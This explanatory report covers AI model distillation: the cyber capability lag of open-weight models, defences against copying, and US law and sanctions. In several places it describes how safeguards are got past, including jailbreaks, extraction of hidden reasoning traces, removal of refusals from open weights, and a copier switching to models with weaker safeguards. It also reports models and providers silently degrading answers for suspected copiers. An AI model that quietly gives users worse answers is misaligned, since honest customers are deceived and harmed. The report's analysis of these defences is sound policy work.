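| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

DeepSeek's result on the simulated network falls outside the headline range. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

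AISI warns that its estimate covers only cyber capabilities and supports no conclusion about other fields. The estimate is also not a forecast of how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed.

CAISI independently reached a similar result, putting GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. But a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

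Kimi K3 came closer to the leaders a month later. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, while the leading American models in that comparison averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. On the 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. On the simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

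Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying without risking a ban. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts would be

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52 percent

One success in ten attempts is too little data to establish the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, whereas a failed attempt on a real network might alert somebody.

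Repeated attempts needn't cost much. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. But on the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

### Whether blocked answers explain the gap

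The Decoder suggests that K3 is worse at cyberattacks than at ordinary coding because Moonshot allegedly trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. The two institutes tested the American models with such filters switched off, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers, and therefore distillers, can hardly reach.

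The explanation is plausible, but other explanations fit the test results equally well. K3 also did far worse than some American models on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and a cyber classifier is not designed to block mathematics. A general weakness on the hardest problems would explain both gaps.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can be better at hacking than the one it was allegedly distilled from. In April 2026, a White House memo claimed that models built through unauthorised distillation don't replicate the full performance of the originals. The next day, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reported tests on ten break-in scenarios based on vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found but not made public. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did better overall than Claude Opus 4.6, from which Zhipu had allegedly distilled it, though Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5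 still beat GLM-5.1.

Ten scenarios from a single tester are a small sample, and nobody has proved that GLM-5.1 learned from Opus. But a developer can add skills to a distilled model through its own reinforcement learning, so the model isn't limited to what its teacher's answers contain. Blocking answers about hacking may slow a follower down without limiting what its model can eventually learn.

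The lag in biology is much harder to estimate. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. Those scores don't show whether GLM-5.2 could guide someone through difficult laboratory work. Neither does CAISI's test of sensitive biology questions, which measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

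### Zhipu's attempt on Fable

Safeguards against misuse may also make a model less useful to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees turned to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards. The other company's model became their main source of answers, and they used Opus mostly to grade those answers.

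This is Anthropic's account of its own product's success, and the company doesn't explain how it learned what Zhipu's employees were thinking. If the account is right, the safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu redirected its campaign and still collected answers about hacking from a leading American model. One company's safeguards can therefore do little to keep a capability from spreading while another company offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

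### Research with military links

Governments also worry about who will use the copies. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation. Some of the papers' authors belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or to institutions linked to it.

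In one paper, members of a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well as it does. In another, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police improved a model with answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry, reportedly distilled Claude into a program for classifying text and proposed using it to monitor social media. These tools are narrow and far less capable than an autonomous hacker or an adviser on biological weapons.

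Cheung claims that distilled models are already in use, or proposed for use, in surveillance, military and cyber operations. The papers mostly describe experiments and proposals, and they don't establish that the PLA runs a model distilled from Claude or GPT in any working system. Most of the public-security research that Cheung found used Chinese models as teachers. Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the experiments involved closed models of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

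Some of the citations also need checking, because three of the notes don't match the claims they're attached to. The note for the Claude experiment, for example, cites a paper on attacks against image-reading models in military command systems. The titles suggest somebody mixed up the three notes, in which case the papers may still support the claims. Cheung also presents one paper as an attempt to hide distillation, but its title and his note describe a way to hide sabotage in a model that several parties train together.

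Cheung argues that published papers show only the minimum of what Chinese institutions can do, because the institutions have good reasons to keep their best work secret. This argument is reasonable, but the extent of any secret military use remains unknown.

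## Technical defences against copying, and what they cost

A provider that wants to keep others from training on its model's answers can act when a customer opens an account, as requests arrive, when it returns an answer, or after a suspicious new model appears. Each defence depends on an assumption about how the copier behaves, and it also burdens honest customers who behave the same way.

### Checking who the customer is

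In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended stronger identity checks, according to Help Net Security. Such a check identifies the user only if the person who passes it is the one who uses the account. Resellers pay other people to pass the checks, so asking for a photo ID makes false accounts more expensive but doesn't reveal who sends the requests. Honest customers give up some time and privacy, and those without the right document or payment card may lose access.

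No identity check can stop a copier who never contacts the provider and instead buys logs of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did.

### Finding a copier among honest accounts

The provider can also monitor how customers use their accounts. The agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use without normal human pauses, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and sudden changes in identifying details. These signs help only if a copier's use looks different from an honest customer's.

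Even a good detector makes many mistakes when copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and 1 in 1,000 belongs to a copier. Its detector catches 95 percent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts:

Copiers caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Honest accounts flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

The provider flags about ten honest accounts for each copier. To flag no more honest accounts than copiers, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Nobody outside the providers knows what share of accounts really belong to copiers. If it were 1 in 100, the same detector would flag about one honest account for each copier.

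A second test of the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. It would leave about 90 copiers and 10 honest customers among the flagged accounts. But the second test would often wrongly flag the same customers as the first. For example, a software company whose coding agents run all night might fail both a test for continuous use and a test for heavy use.

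A detector that misses only a small share of accounts can still let through a lot of data. The 25,000 false accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If a detector missed 5 percent of them, those 1,250 accounts could still collect about 1.4 million exchanges, more than the number of examples used to train OpenThoughts' best student.

Providers therefore also look for links between accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI found a campaign that it connected to people associated with Moonshot AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with a shared pattern. That is about four requests each, too few for volume alone to make an account suspicious. Anthropic, however, found that Moonshot's alleged use of several types of account helped hide that they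 were coordinated.

OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Those totals don't show how many of the accounts belonged to honest customers.

A copier can also spread a campaign across several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have responded by sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on the arrangement and objects that detecting distillation was not part of the forum's publicly stated agenda. It describes the wider American campaign against distillation as an attempt to use security concerns against competitors.

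The agencies suggest sharing network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, although legal uncertainty limits what companies exchange. Sharing could reveal a campaign that looks small to each provider. But it also means that one company's false alarm could cut an honest customer off from several models.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers hide or summarise reasoning traces partly because they expect copiers to value the traces more than ordinary customers do. The Frontier Model Forum calls the use of these traces one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. In July 2026, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

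Fixing the known weaknesses didn't make the next model secure. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports that automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after those fixes, recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 percent of the time on average. The rate fell to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards. For reasoning behind the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

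If the first pair of rates had applied to July's 16,000 requests, the senders would have obtained about 8,600 traces under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. But OpenAI tested its own defences using six attacking models, and human attackers may find methods those models missed.

OpenAI's new protection ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A developer whose software shortens old messages to save tokens could therefore lose some of the model's work. Customers also pay for reasoning that they can't check for mistakes.

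OpenAI also studied how much the exact traces help someone copy a model. It trained two students, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student received the exact traces, and the other received what a customer normally sees, including final answers, reasoning summaries and the record of tool use.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cyber tests than the other student. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after reinforcement learning, the student with the exact traces stayed ahead only when both could use the most computing tested, and did worse than the other with less. This somewhat supports Lambert's and Millidge's view that later training reduces the advantage from distillation. But both students learned from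 the teacher's text, so the study doesn't show how a student without any of it would have done.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared removing a model's visible working with other ways of changing its answers. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 questions about mathematics, code and general subjects. Jiang applied nine versions of the defences to those answers and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each resulting set. The table shows the strongest version of each defence, with the average fall in the teacher's own scores as a measure of what honest users lose.

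| Defence | Student's math score | Student's code score | Student's chat score (out of 10) | Loss for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Freely reword every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Replace 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Remove the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

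Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, and it did so only in math. Jiang suggests that code remained easy to learn because a program already contains the logic of its solution. The defence also reduced the teacher's own math score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent, which would make the model useless to many honest customers.

That fall is hard to interpret because Jiang describes removing the working after the teacher has answered, which should leave a correct final answer correct. If the removal damaged many final answers, the student trained on damaged answers too, and the experiment exaggerates both the protection and its drawbacks. Commercial providers also remove less, since they hide the private trace but can still show the customer a worked solution.

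The small effects of the other defences may also be misleading. The student was already a capable assistant, and Jiang's comparison doesn't include the student's scores before training. If the student had little to learn from this teacher, its scores would have stayed much the same with any defence.

### Answers that teach a student less

Rewording a teacher model's outputs does little to prevent copying, because a student model can still learn from an accurate paraphrase. Antidistillation sampling aims to be more selective. It makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that would harm a student's training, as estimated on a small stand-in model. The paper introducing the method reports that it reduced a student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent.

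*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) showed that those numbers depend heavily on what the copier can do. The paper describes a copier by how many different questions they have, how many requests they can make in total, and what the provider's interface lets a customer send and receive. The original test assumed a copier who asks each of 5,231 school math questions once and trains on the answers without cleaning them.

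Libon and colleagues relaxed these assumptions step by step, testing the defence at five settings that left the teacher at least 70 percent accurate. Simple cleaning of the collected text restored much of the student's lost accuracy. With twice as many requests as questions, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings. When the researchers also allowed an input option that some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its recent models, the student almost fully recovered at all five settings, given enough requests.

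The same defence can therefore look strong or nearly worthless, depending on the test. Libon and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a defence works should state what the copier can do. They also point out that an honest customer will ask again after a wrong answer. If each attempt had an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the customer would need an average of about 1.4 attempts (1/0.7). A realistic test should give the copier at least that many attempts.

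Providers already alter some inputs and outputs. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added made-up tool descriptions to some sessions. The three agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less, but acknowledge that stronger protection can make the model less accurate. Jiang considers the noise needed for language models impractically large.

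*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to avoid any loss for honest users. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The method groups questions by meaning, then sets the random numbers according to the group and how many questions the account has already asked in it.

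If two strangers each ask the same algebra question for the first time, they get the same random numbers and so nearly the same answer. Neither loses anything, because the model might have given that answer anyway, and either can ask again and get fresh random numbers. But a copier who asks the question through 50 accounts gets much the same answer 50 times instead of 50 varied ones.

Diao and colleagues analysed the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. If K accounts each make T requests, the upper limit on that gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of their method, it shrinks only as 1/√T, so with 50 accounts the limit is about seven times (√50) as large. The protection weakens when the copier's questions cover many different groups.

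In experiments, the method reduced how much student models improved but did not stop them from improving. The researchers had a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model answer ten wordings of each question. Training on ordinary answers raised a small Llama model's score on GSM8K, a test of school math, from 43.6 to 73.4 percent. Training on answers produced with the defence raised it to 62.7 percent. Across five combinations of student and test, students trained on the defended answers improved 56 to 81 percent as much as those trained on ordinary ones.

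The test suited the defence, because a copier who asks the same question in ten ways is easy to thwart. Researchers who evaluate a model through many accounts would also get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest that providers offer them separate access without the defence.

### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark may provide evidence of copying afterwards, but it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. A reader is unlikely to notice, but another model trained on the text can acquire a weak version of the same preference. Diao and colleagues describe earlier research that detected this preference in such models even when only a small fraction of their training data was watermarked.

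Suppose a student chooses from the favoured half 51 percent of the time, while a model without the watermark would do so 50 percent of the time. If the choices are independent, the standard error over 100,000 tokens is

0.5 / √100,000 = 0.16 percentage points

The one-point difference is more than six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Such a test could supply some of the evidence missing from the accusations against Chinese companies. A trusted outside organisation could hold the key and test a published model without needing the provider's logs or the developer's training data. But a watermark, like a resemblance in style, would not show who had collected the text.

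The test also depends on the watermark staying largely intact, and a copier could weaken it by heavily rewriting the text before training. Most designs slightly change which words the model chooses, but this probably does little harm to honest users.

### Worse answers for suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Help Net Security lists several ways to do this, including limiting the depth of reasoning and making the style inconsistent. A provider can also send a suspected customer's requests to a weaker model without telling them.

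Secretly giving copiers worse answers has an advantage over banning them. A banned copier can quickly buy another account, but one who notices nothing may keep paying for poor training data. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* reports that Google also makes collected answers less useful and says this has worked. The article adds that some coordinated campaigns now exceed 100 million prompts.

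This defence works only if the copier doesn't check the answers carefully. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality tests to detect countermeasures. A company that notices the answers getting worse can discard them and change accounts.

Wrongly suspected customers are less likely to run such tests. In the base-rate example, 999 of the 1,094 flagged accounts belong to honest people. Under silent routing, they would unknowingly pay full price for a weaker model's answers. A programmer might use faulty code that the better model would have got right. A ban is more disruptive, but the customer knows about it and can appeal. If the provider confirmed the copying before acting, it would spare many of these customers but give the copier more time.

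The agencies recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a provider changes a model's behaviour. That protects only the researchers the provider knows about. Silent changes could also confuse studies of resellers, because if a provider had flagged a reseller's accounts, its changes could look like substitution by the reseller.

### Keeping the model from most customers

Officials and outside analysts disagree about how effective such defences can be. Axios reported in April that Michael Kratsios of the White House expected distilled models' abilities to hold up less well as detection and mitigation improved. In July, Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that America would not beat the distillation ecosystem.

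The strongest defence is to give fewer people access to the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group. A provider can investigate a few organisations far more thoroughly than it can investigate every account holder, but it still has to trust them not to share their access or leak the model's answers.

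The time gained could be valuable to defenders when a capability is dangerous. CNAS warns that Chinese models with the cyber abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.5 would help groups such as Volt Typhoon carry out faster and larger attacks. Volt Typhoon has already positioned itself inside critical American infrastructure.

The delay Anthropic gained is much harder to estimate. For the three and a half months between its staff's first known use of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, ordinary customers and resellers had no authorised way to collect Mythos's answers. But rivals could continue their own research or query another company's model, as Z.ai allegedly did with GPT-5.5.

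Restricted release costs the provider sales and keeps the model from honest customers, including security teams outside the selected organisations. Some customers will buy from a competitor instead. If the competitor's model is nearly as useful for training a copy, copiers can use it too, and the provider may give up months of revenue to delay copying by a much shorter time.

Lambert believes that no leading laboratory will give up its API. Laboratories have strong commercial reasons to keep their APIs, since the revenue helps pay for the next model and a company that withdrew alone would lose its customers to rivals. Restricting one dangerous skill for a limited time costs a company much less than closing its API.

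OpenAI has since released models more widely and relied more on safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI released both models externally in November 2026 although it rates them as Critical for cybersecurity. The safeguards may not withhold everything a copier wants. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that harmless answers can also teach a student model skills useful for attacks.

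## Contracts, laws and sanctions against copying

No US law forbids distillation as such, and The Straits Times describes the technique as legal and common around the world. A provider that wants to stop someone from training a rival model on its answers has to rely on its contract with the customer, or on laws Congress wrote for other kinds of copying, theft and fraud.

### What the customer agrees to

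OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. The ban depends on the purpose, not the technique. OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom versions of its models by distillation, according to CNAS. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that providers tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems. The model router OpenRouter has a setting, off by default, that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation.

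A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If an American start-up opens an OpenAI account in its own name and trains a rival model on the answers, OpenAI can sue it in a US court. But a programmer in Shanghai who buys access from a transfer station has an agreement with the station, not with Anthropic. A company that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, may have no relevant agreement with Anthropic either. Anthropic could claim that the company induced someone else to break the terms, but would have to show that the company knew about the terms and caused the breach.

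Someone who opens a false account accepts the terms under somebody else's name, so the provider would have to prove which company that person worked for and how much the provider lost. The loss is hard to calculate when the copier paid for many of the accounts and nobody knows how much the answers improved the finished model. A court order to stop using the model would achieve little if its weights were already public. A Chinese court would have to recognise an American judgment before the provider could collect money in China.

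### Copyright, trade secrets and fraud

To win a copyright claim, a provider must own the copyright in a work and show that somebody copied protected parts of it. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author, so many of a model's answers may have no copyright. If an answer is copyrighted, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms pass that right to the customer.

The copier could also claim fair use, an exception to copyright that American AI companies themselves rely on. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A court might be less likely to find fair use when a student model competes directly with its teacher.

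A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. To win a claim, the provider must show both that it had such a secret and that somebody acquired it by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. Using false accounts might count as improper means. Ordinary answers are weak candidates for trade secrets because the provider sells them to anyone it accepts as a customer. The hidden reasoning trace is a stronger candidate because the provider encrypts it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

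The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. According to Just Security, the Act may fit better than trade-secret law because the copiers deliberately used fraudulent credentials. But the Supreme Court held in 2021 that using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose does not by itself break this law. A paying customer who trains a rival model has therefore probably not committed a computer crime, while someone who uses a stolen key probably has. An account that a reseller opened with a hired person's ID is harder to classify.

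Wire fraud requires a deliberate scheme to obtain money or property by sending false statements electronically. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may qualify. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend to cause a financial loss, so having paid for its accounts might not protect a copier. Prosecutors would still have to show that the copier obtained property and that its lies mattered to the provider's decision to serve it.

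Both fraud laws concern how the copier got access, which providers can document from their own records, so prosecutors wouldn't need to know what happened in the copier's data centre. But they would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial, and Microsoft faced a similar problem when it sued the Storm-2139 network. Just Security therefore recommends starting with national-security powers, which the government can use without a trial.

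### What Washington has done

In the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them defend themselves and hold foreign copiers accountable. The memorandum didn't make distillation a crime, because only Congress can do that. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gave companies some of that help by listing techniques to look for and defences to try.

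The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the entities behind them. Officials would then have to decide whether to add those entities to the Commerce Department's Entity List. US companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on that list. The bill would also authorise blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it.

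The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. A more modest October proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

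The government could add companies to the Entity List without a new law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property.

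An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the US blacklist in 2025, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had listed no open-weight developer over distillation.

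The measures since the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November have mostly concerned chips. A rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lawmakers have also been negotiating chip restrictions for the annual defence bill.

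### Why export rules miss an API

Putting a company on the US Entity List would have a limited effect on distillation. It would give providers a reason to screen for the company, but it might not forbid them to answer its requests. US export rules cover commodities, software and technology that are sent abroad or given to a foreign person, and a customer who queries Claude receives only an answer. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, doesn't treat API inference (running a model for a remote customer) as a controlled item.

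BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If Anthropic's allegations are right, Zhipu was still collecting Claude's reasoning through false accounts in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's own rules already barred Zhipu, so even if the law had banned serving it, Anthropic would still have had to recognise any false accounts.

In June 2026, ten days after CNAS published its paper, the Commerce Department acted as though it could control API access by imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Four House members demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal-technology company sued, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. The episode shows that the government can interrupt API access in practice, but it leaves open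 whether the export rules cover that access.

The November rule fills a neighbouring gap. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore apparently rent them in other countries. The rule now requires a licence for data centres that give such companies access to a large amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units:

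12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips

That is fewer than the 1,024 H100s that Olmo 3's developers used at peak. So the rule can affect a company that needs to rent chips for training, but it isn't aimed mainly at customers who buy answers from a model.

CNAS recommends two ways for the government to restrict API access. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over inference APIs. The president could declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and bar American companies from serving named Chinese developers. CNAS and Just Security both suggest starting with limited measures and moving to full blocking sanctions only if the copying continues. Just Security warns that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

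### Why providers hesitate to share what they see

Comparing signals would help providers find a campaign spread across several companies, but two bodies of law make their lawyers cautious. One is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. Sharing information about customers can look like a step towards collusion, particularly if several providers then refuse to serve the same customer.

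The US government addressed a similar worry about cyber-threat information in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and doesn't include prices. Congress added an antitrust exemption in 2015. These measures don't clearly cover distillation, since a copier usually abuses a commercial service without breaking into a network or using malware.

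The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' communications and records. One exception lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a suspicious account, the warning may mainly protect Anthropic's property rather than its own. CNAS considers it unsettled how the law applies to sharing such information across the industry.

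CNAS wants the government to issue guidance that clearly permits companies to share account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can find out that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. With an ordinary hash, changing one word produces a different code, so the tens of thousands of prompt variations that Anthropic described would not match. Providers would need a method that also recognises similar texts.

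Clearer law would speed up information sharing but wouldn't make it complete. When CNAS published its paper in June, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share such information.

### Who else the rules would hit

Lambert warned in *The Distillation Panic* that broad rules would harm ordinary research and American companies that build on open models. The danger to research depends on how a law defines the banned conduct. A law against training on another model's outputs would cover OpenThoughts and Olmo 3, whose developers used open-weight teachers and published what they did. H.R. 8283 is narrower, because its definition of a "model extraction attack" lists methods of unauthorised access and its penalties target entities linked to countries of concern.

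Sanctions on Chinese developers could still hurt the American companies that use their models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If the Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Moonshot, American companies could no longer pay it for services. They would also have to work out whether they could legally keep using weights they had already downloaded.

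Critics also accuse the American companies of inconsistency, because they trained their models on other people's work. Just Security acknowledges that American laboratories used data scraped from the internet, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. The companies can answer that they didn't open thousands of accounts under false names to get that text. That is a good argument for punishing the use of false accounts, but a much weaker one for a general rule against learning from someone else's outputs.

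Providers' terms also restrain American start-ups, which providers can easily sue, more effectively than the Chinese developers they are most worried about. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, could lawfully use Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, but using Claude or GPT that way would break the provider's terms. If Moonshot's model learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, an American developer may acquire some of Claude's skills second-hand from a Chinese company.

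### Delay or price

So far, the law has probably raised the price of copying more than it has delayed it. Each lawsuit or criminal investigation makes false accounts riskier to supply, and resellers can charge more to cover that risk. But resold tokens cost 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, so the grey-market price would have to rise to between 3.3 and 10 times its current level before a copier paid as much as a lawful customer. Sanctions could cost a developer much more if it needs foreign customers or investors, although the US has not yet used them against distillation.

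Some evidence points to delay from other causes. Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed source attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both companies' accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's is a forecast. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

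Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation would sooner affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would have a major effect on pre-training for flagship models. If he is right, legal limits on access to chips are more likely to cause a long delay than legal limits on distillation, and they would also delay companies that have never distilled a model. Some data centres that already rent computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS will decide case by case.

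## What closed release keeps that open weights give up

Copiers can get past account checks, hidden reasoning and contracts, and rivals can build an equal model without copying anything, so it isn't obvious what a developer still gains by keeping its weights private. Suppose a company has just finished a model that is clearly ahead of all others, and can either sell access through an API or publish the weights. The table covers the next two years. Entries marked E are based on evidence from real models, and entries marked A are based on the assumption that this model's case would go like earlier ones.

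| Time | Question | API-only release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Who can run it? | Customers, and excluded users who buy resold access (E) | Anyone with the hardware or an account with a hosting company (E) |
| Day 1 | How faithful is it? | The original, without its raw reasoning (E) | The original in full (E) |
| Day 1 | Which safeguards apply? | Refusals, filters and monitoring, unless a jailbreak works (E) | Refusals, which users can remove (E) |
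| Day 1 | What can the developer undo? | It can suspend the model, close accounts and change filters (E) | It can stop offering the file but can't recall copies (E) |
| 6 months | Who can run it? | The same people, while anyone can run an open-weight follower that comes close (A) | Anyone, including in modified versions (E) |
| 6 months | How faithful is it? | The follower is uneven across skills (E) | The original, or versions tuned for particular tasks (E) |
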